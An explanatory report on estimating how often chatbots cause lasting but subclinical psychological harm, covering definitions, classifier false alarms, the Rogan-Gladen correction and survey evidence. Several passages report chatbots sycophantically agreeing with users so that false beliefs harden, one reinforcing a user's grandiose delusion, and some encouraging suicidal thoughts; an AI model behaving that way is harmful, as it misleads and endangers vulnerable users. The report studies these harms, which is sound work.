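# Measuring the prevalence of subclinical psychological harm from companion and assistant chatbots

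## What is subclinical psychological harm, and what does a prevalence figure state?

Subclinical psychological harm from chatbots is a lasting worsening of a user's mood, beliefs, relationships or functioning that falls short of a diagnosable disorder or an emergency. Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language, and current ones run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to plausibly continue whatever the user writes. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, mostly for practical tasks but also for company, comfort and advice on personal troubles. A few users have died by suicide or entered psychiatric care after long involvement with a chatbot, and courts, newspapers and clinicians have recorded some of those cases. People who only grow lonelier, sleep worse or hold a mistaken idea more firmly are much less likely to be recorded, and nobody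 has a reliable count of them.

The word "subclinical" comes from medicine, where depression is a well-studied example. Diagnostic manuals require a certain number of symptoms of a certain severity and duration, and some people have real symptoms but do not meet these criteria. *Long-Term Effect of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Managing Subclinical Depression*, a review of treatment studies, describes subclinical depression as at least two depressive symptoms for at least two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure, with significant impairment, in a person who does not meet the criteria for a depressive disorder. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The prevalence and risk of developing major depression*, pooled 19 studies that followed people over time. People with subclinical depression, also called subthreshold depression, developed major depression at about three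 times the rate of people with no depression. The manuals have no entry for chatbot harm, so each research team has to set its own threshold.

### Three cases short of a diagnosis

People can become lonelier by withdrawing from others in small ways. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds in a Reddit forum about Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. One teenager had used the app so much that they stopped answering the friend who had shown it to them, and still regretted it. Another felt empty when they tried to quit and had come to like talking to bots more than to people. Neither post would support a diagnosis, but either change would be a loss to the person if it lasted.

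Emotional dependence is attachment to or reliance on a chatbot that displaces relationships or obligations, or causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Teenagers in the same forum described skipping meals and classes and badly disrupting their sleep. One lay awake, afraid that the character they called their lover would be gone by morning.

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief simply by agreeing with it. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they go along with the user whether or not the user is right. Suppose a woman half suspects that her colleagues want her gone, and asks a chatbot about it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models such a user as perfectly rational. She follows Bayes' rule, so her belief in a hypothesis h after new evidence d is proportional to p(d | h), the probability of that evidence if h is true, multiplied by her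 earlier belief in h. This works well when the evidence comes from the world, but a sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from those that fit the hypothesis she has just typed in, and she counts them as independent support. If each example is twice as probable under her suspicion as under the innocent explanation, three of them take her from even odds to eight to one, whatever her colleagues are actually doing. Averaged over users who start with different hunches, the chance of settling on any particular hypothesis is the same as before the chat, so people become more confident without getting nearer to the truth. This result holds even if the user has no wish for flattery, but it assumes that she takes the chatbot for an unbiased source, and real users may discount what it tells them.

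In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe a severe case in which a man who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment fell into a three-week spiral, convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He developed paranoia, insomnia and anorexia, and had no previous psychiatric diagnosis. Some of the other cases they gather ended in death. They use "AI psychosis" as a provisional label for delusions that emerge or intensify during sustained chatbot use, and stress that it is not a formal diagnosis. The suspicious employee differs from that man in degree, since she still works and sleeps and can consider that she might be wrong. Whether there are many people like her for every one like him is an empirical question.

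### Exposure, distress, potential harm and attributable harm

A headline number about chatbots and mental health may describe any of four quantities, and they differ enormously in size.

Exposure means using a chatbot for support. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. This figure measures opportunities for both harm and help, so it would be the same even if every conversation had helped.

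Some users are already distressed when they turn to a chatbot. In the study that Gawel covered, almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI sought such help from it. A search of conversations for signs of despair will therefore find some, but the despair may have begun before the conversation. The same is true of the signs of psychosis or mania in OpenAI's weekly figures on ChatGPT users. Of the 318 posts by teenagers, 24 gave loneliness or isolation as a reason for taking up Character.AI, and 24 described losing relationships and becoming more isolated as use continued. A single survey question about loneliness would count both groups without distinguishing between them.

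Potential harm is something in the exchange itself that could do damage, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion or a user leaving every decision to it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) based their study, *From Reliance to Overreliance*, on the distinction between potential and actual harm. They labelled 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, recording both how people relied on the chatbot and what happened to them as a result. Behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72) and observable harm in 10.5% (about 12), so at least 60 contained such behaviours without visible harm. The team holds that reliance is not harmful in itself but becomes a concern when it is compulsive or exclusive, or erodes the person's own judgement. Transcripts can also miss harm, since a user may lose sleep for months and never mention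 it to the chatbot.

Attributable harm is the part of the observed harm that would not have occurred without the chatbot. Suppose 200 of 1,000 regular users are lonelier after a year, but 150 of them would have grown lonelier anyway. The attributable harm is then 50 people, or 5% of users rather than 20%. Researchers cannot observe how those users would have fared without the chatbot, so they compare them with similar people who did not use one. If the chatbot also kept 30 other users from growing lonelier, a well-matched comparison group would have 180 lonelier people per 1,000. The difference of 20 between the groups would correctly estimate the chatbot's net effect, but it would be less than half the number of people harmed.

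### Companion and assistant chatbots

A definition of exposure must also specify the type of chatbot. Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. Assistant chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose tools. Law, research and press coverage often treat the two as separate products with separate risks.

Some people use assistant chatbots for companionship and companion chatbots for practical tasks. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users and interviewed 30 people. They found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Earlier studies that they cite found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion, and around a tenth of Replika users have practical purposes.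 Their own participants all used the chatbot for more than three hours a week, so the survey shows that the overlap exists among heavy users but cannot show how common it is among other users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, add that people sometimes form relationships with assistants unintentionally while using them to get work done.

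The technical difference is also shrinking. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, and that companions still differ in their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. This makes cases harder to count, because a survey that asks about "AI companions" by brand will miss someone who confides in ChatGPT every night and include someone who uses Replika to fix a cover letter.

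### What a figure has to state

Prevalence is the share of a stated group that has a condition during a stated period. Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise in a stated group over a stated period. Prevalence depends on both incidence and how long the condition lasts. Suppose 1% of users become dependent each month and stay so for three months on average. At any moment about 3% are dependent, and over a year about twelve new cases arise per hundred users. A company could correctly quote the first figure while a critic quoted the second. When people are followed for different lengths of time, epidemiologists measure incidence per person-year. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, divided the number of people newly diagnosed with major depression by the total years of follow-up, so that 100 people followed for two years contribute 200 person-years.

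A rate's denominator is the total it is a share of, such as people, users, users in a week, conversations or messages. Nguyen and colleagues found the same behaviours in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of users' individual turns. They had also excluded 41 transcripts of pure role-play, reasonably, because lines spoken in character need not reflect the user's state of mind. Adding those transcripts to the denominator, and counting no cases among them, lowers the 63.2% to 46%. None of these percentages describes the two apps' users in general. The donors came from a survey of 303 adults, of whom 167 agreed to share their chats, and people who agree may well differ from those who refuse.

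Shares of users and of a population are just as easy to confuse. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* analyses companionship use in its full sample but dependence only among the users. If one in ten older people used a chatbot for company and one in five of those users were dependent, the prevalence of dependence would be 20% among users and 2% among older people.

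In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer a template for stating such choices explicitly: among which subjects, with what exposure, how many of which event, in what period? Their worked example counts the conversations per calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This number of conversations would measure potential harm. Without such a question, they argue, a raw count of incidents mixes people's readiness to report, the amount of use, and the frequency of harm per use. A doubling of reports could come from any of these.

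The template still leaves the threshold to whoever defines the event, and the choice of threshold changes the figure a great deal. Zhang and colleagues gathered 113 studies of subthreshold depression, covering 1.13 million people. The estimates ranged from 1.51% to 41.27%, with a pooled value of 11.02%. Studies that applied a diagnostic manual averaged 9.97%, and those that used other measures, such as self-report questionnaires, averaged 13.41%. Estimates vary this much even for a condition with decades of research and a familiar list of symptoms, both of which chatbot dependence lacks. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, cite a survey of 1,000 users, from a separate team led by a different Zhang, that classed 76% of them as lightly to moderately dependent. A threshold that three quarters of users cross probably includes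 a lot of ordinary habit. Many scales in this field are adapted from older ones for smartphone or internet addiction, and some do not distinguish relying on a chatbot for homework from relying on it for affection.

The definition of subclinical harm also requires a worsening that lasts. A questionnaire given once can show that a person is lonely, but showing that they have become lonelier and stayed so requires either repeated measurement or trust in the person's memory. Because the definition excludes diagnosable illness, a study that never checks for it will count some seriously ill people as mild cases.

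A complete prevalence claim specifies a group, a period, a threshold and a cause. An example would be "X% of adults in a given country who used a chatbot for company at least weekly in 2026 scored Y points higher on a loneliness scale for at least six months, and would not have done so without the chatbot." Published figures commonly leave out one or more of these elements, most often the cause, which readers then tend to assume.

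### The state of the evidence

A scoping review describes what a field has studied without pooling the results into one estimate. Diel and colleagues searched five databases in September 2025, ran a supplementary search that November, and found 3,137 articles. They kept the 119 that dealt with chatbots based on large language models and focused on harm to mental health.

| Topic | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
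|---|---|---|
| General discussion of possible harms | 32 | All conceptual, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots, mostly with invented prompts |
| Cognitive overreliance (handing thinking tasks to a chatbot) | 15 | Mixed, with three experiments |
| Emotional or social dependence | 36 | 19 one-time correlational studies, one longitudinal study, one experiment |
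| "AI psychosis" | 7 | Six conceptual papers, one test of chatbots |

The conceptual literature left unclear how often psychological, relational and cognitive harms occur and how they affect users. The table partly explains why empirical work had not answered these questions. An invented prompt can show that a chatbot is capable of a bad answer, but not how that answer would affect a real user. A correlation between heavy use and depression, measured at a single point in time, cannot show which came first. Diel and colleagues also warn against treating the number of papers as evidence that harm is common, because they excluded work on benefits by design, admitted preprints, and did not grade the quality of the studies.

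The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, reached a similar conclusion. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on the psychological effects of companion chatbots as early and mixed. Some studies tie heavy use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with people, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and some detect no measurable effect on dependence or social health. They found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental illness, but noted research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use chatbots more heavily. The lack of clear evidence is only weakly reassuring, because few of the studies then available could have detected a causal effect. The practical obstacles they name are that outside researchers have had little access to records of real conversations and that hardly anyone had yet followed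 users for long.

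## Why are rare harms hard to count?

Better access to conversations and longer follow-up would help researchers, but survey questions, clinicians and log classifiers (language models that label stored conversations for signs of distress or harm) would still misclassify some people. When a harm is rare, nearly everyone is unaffected, so even a tiny error rate among unaffected people can produce more false cases than real ones.

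### How false alarms outnumber true cases

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test, question or classifier detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the condition is.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and conceded that useful detection means tolerating some false positives. Suppose the true prevalence among a million users is 0.07%, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would find 630 of the 700 true cases and wrongly flag about 999 of the other 999,300 users. Only 39% of the 1,629 flagged users would be true cases, and the classifier would flag 0.16% of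 all users, more than twice the true prevalence.

Catching every true case would raise the positive predictive value only to 41%. Raising specificity to 99.99% would lift it to 86%, and lowering specificity to 99% would cut it to 6%. Such low predictive values surprise most people even when the condition is less rare. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the textbook case of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is right 95% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A person who tests positive has only a 16% chance of being ill, though intuition suggests about 95%.

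A classifier's count is too low only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms, and for rare harms they often do not. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that judge the work of automated transaction agents, concludes that any rate from a judge with low sensitivity is a large undercount, but enough false alarms can cancel or reverse the undercount. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, address this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content to estimate how often users see material that breaks the rules. Missing a tenth of the cases can lower the estimate by at most a tenth, but when violations are rare, false alarms can raise it to many times the true rate. The team therefore writes its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping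 sensitivity acceptable. By their formula, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity overstates any prevalence below about 1% and understates any prevalence above it.

### Correcting the flagged share

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the true prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The flagged share is the sum of the true cases detected and the non-cases wrongly flagged:

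flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if nobody had the condition. Dividing by the denominator scales up what remains, mainly to allow for missed cases. In the example of a million users, the correction turns the flagged 0.16% back into 0.07%.

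It works exactly there because the example stipulates the error rates. In practice researchers have to estimate them, and for a rare harm a minute error in specificity can change the answer completely. Suppose that a classifier flags 0.07% of users and has a sensitivity of 80%:

| Specificity | False alarms per million non-cases | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.088% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.075% |
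| 99.95% | 500 | 0.025% |
| 99.93% | 700 | 0 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | −0.038% (impossible) |

Specificity differs by only 0.06 percentage points between the second and fourth rows, but the estimate falls from 750 cases per million users to none. Changes in sensitivity have a less abrupt effect. At 99.99% specificity, halving the sensitivity to 40% doubles the corrected estimate to 0.15%. A negative estimate means the assumed error rates cannot be right for the group under study. The correction also fails when a classifier flags nobody, as happened in one batch in *Catching One in Five*. There may have been no cases, or the classifier may have missed them all, and no formula can distinguish these two possibilities.

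Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of 225 women tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the same rapid test gave one false positive among 32 women without HIV, which implies a specificity of 96.9%. With that figure, the corrected prevalence drops to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity was measured on only 32 women.

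A similar problem undermined a prominent Covid-19 study. In April 2020 researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies and found 50 positives, or 1.5%. After adjusting the sample to match the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the official case count. Their estimate of the test's false positive rate came from 401 blood samples known to be negative, two of which tested positive. In *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, Toulis (2020) points out that two in 401 is compatible with a false positive rate from 0.06% to 1.79%, and that a rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positives with no infections at all. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this uncertainty, they got a 95% interval of zero to 1.8% for the infection rate. A condition that affects 0.07% of users is about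 twenty times rarer than a positive result was in that study.

The error rates measured on the validation data also have to hold for the people under study. A classifier that performs well on invented conversations with blatant delusions may do worse with real users, who hint, joke, quote song lyrics and write fiction.

### Small samples and careless answers

Even a perfect test leaves sampling error. Suppose researchers interview 2,000 chatbot users and find no cases of some harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and advised using it for samples of more than 30 (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,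 1995). For 2,000 people the limit is 0.15%, so finding no cases would be compatible with as many as 150,000 cases among 100 million users.

Finding a few cases is not much more informative. At a true rate of 0.1%, a survey of 2,000 people would find two cases on average, but about one in seven such surveys would find none, and about as many would find four or more. To estimate a prevalence of 0.07% to within a fifth of its value, researchers would need a random sample of about 137,000 people, compared with about 860 for a prevalence of 10%.

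Careless answers can inflate estimates of rare harms, and a larger sample does not correct this. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and 1% of 2,000 survey respondents answer yes or no at random. These 20 people add about ten false cases to the two real ones expected. The measured rate is then 0.6%, six times the true rate. With 200,000 respondents it would still be 0.6%, only with a narrower margin of error.

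Surveys have overestimated rare events. Gelman (2025), in *It's JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research*, criticises a survey in which 7% of 10,000 American adults said they had been present at a mass shooting. A rough calculation from the number of shootings gives under 1%, though commenters on the post noted that a shooting at a parade or on a campus could have thousands of witnesses. Gelman also recalls two comparisons with firmer benchmarks by David Hemenway, a health policy researcher. About 1.5% of American adults were paying members of the National Rifle Association, but 4% to 10% of survey respondents claimed to be. Fewer than 3% of households bought *Sports Illustrated*, but 15% of respondents said they subscribed.

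*Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) examined who gives such answers. In an earlier survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 4% of Americans said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to ward off the virus. The team repeated the survey with 600 people and then with 688, and got 4% both times. They had added questions to catch inattentive respondents and people who say yes to everything, such as whether the respondent had ever suffered a fatal heart attack (5.8% said yes). In the second sample, they also asked people who reported swallowing cleaning products to confirm it and describe what they did. After these checks, one report remained, from a person who claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds and described the experience in random letters.

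Careless respondents made up 23% of the first sample and 33% of the second, so the 1% in the calculation above is optimistic for online surveys. Attention checks and follow-up questions are easy to add, and a survey of severe chatbot harm deserves little trust without them. Attention checks may also remove some real cases, since exhausted or unwell people are more likely to fail them.

### Checking flagged and unflagged people

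The best remedy for a classifier's unknown error rates is to have people check a random sample of its decisions, drawn from the same population that the estimate describes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for researchers, advises reviewing unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. Reviewers who check only flagged cases can find false alarms but not the cases the classifier missed.

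In the example of a million users, suppose that reviewers read the conversations of 400 of the 1,629 flagged users and confirm 39% of the 400 as true cases. Sampling error is then about five percentage points either way, so this modest amount of review gives a fairly precise estimate that true cases among flagged users make up between 0.055% and 0.071% of all users.

Cases among the unflagged users are much harder to count. The classifier missed 70 true cases among more than 998,000 unflagged users, or about one in 14,000. If reviewers check 1,000 of these users and find no case, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. That would mean about 3,000 missed cases per million, compared with the 630 the classifier found, so its sensitivity could be as low as 17%. To lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.01%, reviewers would have to check 30,000 unflagged users without finding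 a case.

Researchers who measure specificity separately, on known non-cases, need many of them for the same reason. To show that specificity is at least 99.99%, they would need about 30,000 non-cases with no false positives. Dobi and colleagues therefore base their validation budget on the number of negatives. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an automated extractor to find pregnancies and fetal harm in police crash reports, reviewers found no false positives among 27 true negatives. The paper rightly does not treat this as proof that the extractor never produces false positives, because finding none in 27 is compatible with a false positive rate of about 10%.

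Teams can save effort by checking more of the cases where errors are likely, provided that they weight the results afterwards. *Counting the Uncounted* sampled 25 of 1,467 low-scoring hits, so each of the 25 counted as 58.7 hits in its rates. At Pinterest, sampling by a risk score raised the share of violations in the sample six- to elevenfold. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method of this kind that gives valid estimates no matter how biased the language model's labels are, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being checked by a person. A company that reviews only flagged conversations doesn't meet this condition, because the unflagged ones have no chance of being checked.

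Even careful designs can run short of cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each of its benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), with the goal of confirming 100 true violations. That many proved hard to find, and the estimates of sensitivity stayed very uncertain.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of cases when those cases are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote, which usually corrects individual errors, made the results slightly worse because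 the typical student was more often wrong than right about a cancerous cell. The students were not specialists and received no feedback during the main task, so clinicians reading transcripts may do better. In a later experiment on a medical labelling platform, people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their practice images showed cancerous cells. This is another reason to give reviewers a sample with a high proportion of flagged cases, preferably without telling them which ones the classifier flagged.

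### Why milder harms pose a different problem

Most of these difficulties shrink when a harm is common. If 10% of a million users have become lonelier, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity finds 90,000 of them and wrongly flags only 900 other users, so 99% of the people it flags are true cases. If the true rate is 20%, twenty careless respondents among 2,000 would raise the measured rate to only 20.3%. The same pattern appears in Litman and colleagues' data, where careless respondents were at least eight times as likely as attentive ones to report drinking or gargling bleach, but only two to three times as likely to report using household cleaner on their skin, which was more common.

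The correction is also less sensitive to errors in specificity when a harm is more common. Suppose a classifier flags 13.5% of users, and we assume its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. The corrected prevalence is 10%. If specificity is actually 94%, the corrected prevalence is 8.9%, so an error of one percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by about a tenth.

Sensitivity and specificity are meaningful only once people agree on who is a true case. Loneliness and reliance on a chatbot come in degrees, unlike deaths or hospital admissions, so the count depends on the chosen cut-off, as it does for subthreshold depression. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve. A team that counts everyone more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average will report 6.7%, and a team that sets the cut-off at one standard deviation will report 15.9%, a difference of about 92,000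 people per million users. Neither a larger sample nor the Rogan-Gladen correction would remove this difference, because the teams define a case differently.

Vague wording has the same effect. Litman and colleagues found that some attentive respondents who reported using household cleaner on their skin had only washed their hands with antibacterial soap. Pinterest has written policies and expert reviewers, but Dobi and colleagues found that most false positives there were borderline content. In many policy areas, ambiguous cases and changes in the mix of topics caused more of the variation in daily figures than sampling error did, and labelling more items did not make the figures more trustworthy. Researchers who study mild harm would likewise often gain more by publishing the full distribution of scores, so that others can apply their own thresholds, than by recruiting another thousand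 respondents.

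## What do population surveys find, and where do they mislead?

Surveys should be the best way to count milder harms, because a sample of a few thousand people can measure a common harm fairly precisely and include people who would never see a clinician, file a complaint or let a researcher read their conversations. But most large surveys about chatbots ask how people use them or what they think of them. Very few ask whether something in the respondent's own life has got worse and stayed worse.

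### How many people use chatbots for support

The main British figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 people. In the past year, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes (companionship, emotional support or social interaction), but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If a harm such as dependence takes regular use to develop, the group at risk is closer to a tenth of the population than to a third.

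Estimates for American adults differ much more. WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* cites a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 16% of adults had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports 53.6%, from a nationally representative survey of 507 adults for George Mason University in December 2025. Sampling error for 507 people is about plus or minus four percentage points, so it cannot explain the gap. Wording probably explains more of it, because the George Mason figure covers help with "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", and a respondent could count asking ChatGPT to plan a hectic week.

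Some of the disagreement arises because the surveys use different denominators. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, the survey by Dorit Hadar Shoval that Gawel covered, found that 29.3% of its 584 participants had sought emotional support or coping advice from AI, but all of them already used generative AI. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49% of American adults have used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center. If 29.3% of those users sought support, they would make up about 14% of all adults, which is close to KFF's figure.

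Among young people the estimates run from about an eighth to about three quarters. TechCrunch's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* covers a Pew survey of teenagers, and Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* gives its sample size. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, asked about advice for low moods, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) repeated the survey the following year. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a study by the polling company Gallup. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) includes a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, and the highest figure comes from Alabama Public Radio's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). Broader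 questions tend to produce higher figures:

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch (Pew) | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | Americans aged 12–21 | Advice when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* | American adolescents and young adults | Mental health advice | About 20% |
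| Gault (Gallup) | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
| NPR (JED) | 5,500 American pupils aged 9–17 | Schoolwork, plus company or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |
| Alabama Public Radio | American teenagers | Advice, flirting or deep conversation, at least once | Nearly three quarters |

The broad questions cover many kinds of use. For example, a 17-year-old told NPR that she has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. McBain and colleagues' survey and its repeat are more useful together than any single row, since they suggest that use for mental health advice grew by about half in a year.

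Survey estimates also depend on whom the questions are about and who answers them. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. An estimate based on parents' answers would have missed about a fifth of the teenage users.

WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* reports a survey of about 1,000 students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The full headline adds "or knows someone who has", so the figure includes students who have not had such a relationship themselves. Suppose each student has 20 friends and would know about any such relationship among them. If p is the true share of students who have had one, the chance that neither a student nor any of the 20 friends has is (1 − p)²¹. If 19% of students answer yes, p is only about 1%.

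### What people think chatbots do to others

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). For loneliness, 39% said they do more to hurt, 19% said they do more to help, 14% chose neither, and 27% were not sure. The gap was similar for depression (36% hurt, 17% help) and smaller for stress (29% hurt, 22% help).

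The 39% is the share of all adults who think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness. It measures opinions about other people, not the share of lonely users whom chatbots harm, and about half of all adults have never used a chatbot. Among adults under 30, who are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, 49% held this view. They may be drawing on their own or their friends' experience, or they may have seen more of the news coverage.

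People seem to judge chatbots more favorably when asked about effects on themselves. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew's main report on the same survey, found that nearly everyone who used chatbots for health information thought it helpful. *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that in February 2026, more Americans said chatbots helped their own productivity, knowledge and creativity than said chatbots hurt them. These topics differ from loneliness, so the comparison is loose. But communication researchers have long found that people expect media to affect others more than themselves, and opinion surveys about chatbots probably reflect this tendency.

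### Do frequent users have more symptoms?

Some surveys combine questions about AI use with a standard measure of symptoms. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Respondents said how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often they had experienced each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and clinicians typically treat 10 as the threshold for referral.

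Of the respondents, 10.3% used AI at least daily. Among these daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, income, education and other characteristics, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of scoring that high.

The average difference in symptoms was small. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it daily scored 1.08 points higher and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The heaviest users therefore had no more symptoms than daily users, though the margins of error overlap. Personal use was linked to symptoms, but use for work or school was not. The link appeared among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24, the adults the public worries about most.

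If daily AI use caused the whole adjusted difference, about 26.7% of daily users would have scored 10 or more without AI, instead of 32.0%. Daily users make up 10.3% of adults, so the extra 5.3 percentage points would be, at most, roughly 0.5% of all adults. This estimate subtracts anyone whom AI helped and leaves out harms other than depression. It also counts only people at or above a clinical threshold, while subclinical harm would show up mainly as small increases below it. There, a one-point average difference could mean slight worsening for many people or severe worsening for a few.

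Perlis and colleagues stress that their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use more AI, or with neither causing the other. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, gives a reason to take these alternatives seriously. It found no link between overall frequency of AI use and depressive symptoms. Use for chat or companionship, which 19.3% of students reported, was slightly associated with more symptoms (a coefficient of 0.039), but use for writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057) was more strongly associated. Programming with AI is unlikely to harm students' mood more than confiding in it does. It is more plausible that students under pressure used AI more because they had more essays and code to finish, and a similar explanation could account for the link with companionship.

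Surveys of younger people also cannot show whether AI use came before or after the problems associated with it. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than others, and JED found that pupils who used AI when distressed were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts. Both teams acknowledge this limit. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina whose team has studied middle schoolers in one state, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse.

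False beliefs are harder to measure with a questionnaire. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux wrote 16 statements based on common delusions and asked 846 American users of generative AI aged 18 to 25 whether they agreed. About 8% agreed that they had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI. About 14% agreed that AI can reveal the truth that they are a special, unique or powerful person. Agreement was much more common among the 241 users with high scores on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. In this group, 17.8% agreed with the statement about hidden truths, compared with 3.6% of the other users. A high score on the screening questionnaire is a reason for a clinical evaluation but is not a diagnosis.

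These shares are more than a hundred times OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but agreeing with a statement is a far weaker test. Some of the statements also have innocent readings. For example, 13% agreed that AI treats them in a special way because of who they are, which is true in a sense of a chatbot that remembers past conversations. The statement that drew the most agreement (19%) described AI as essentially an attempt by the powerful to control the world, which many people believe as a political opinion. The questionnaire also had no question about whether a belief had grown stronger since the person began using AI.

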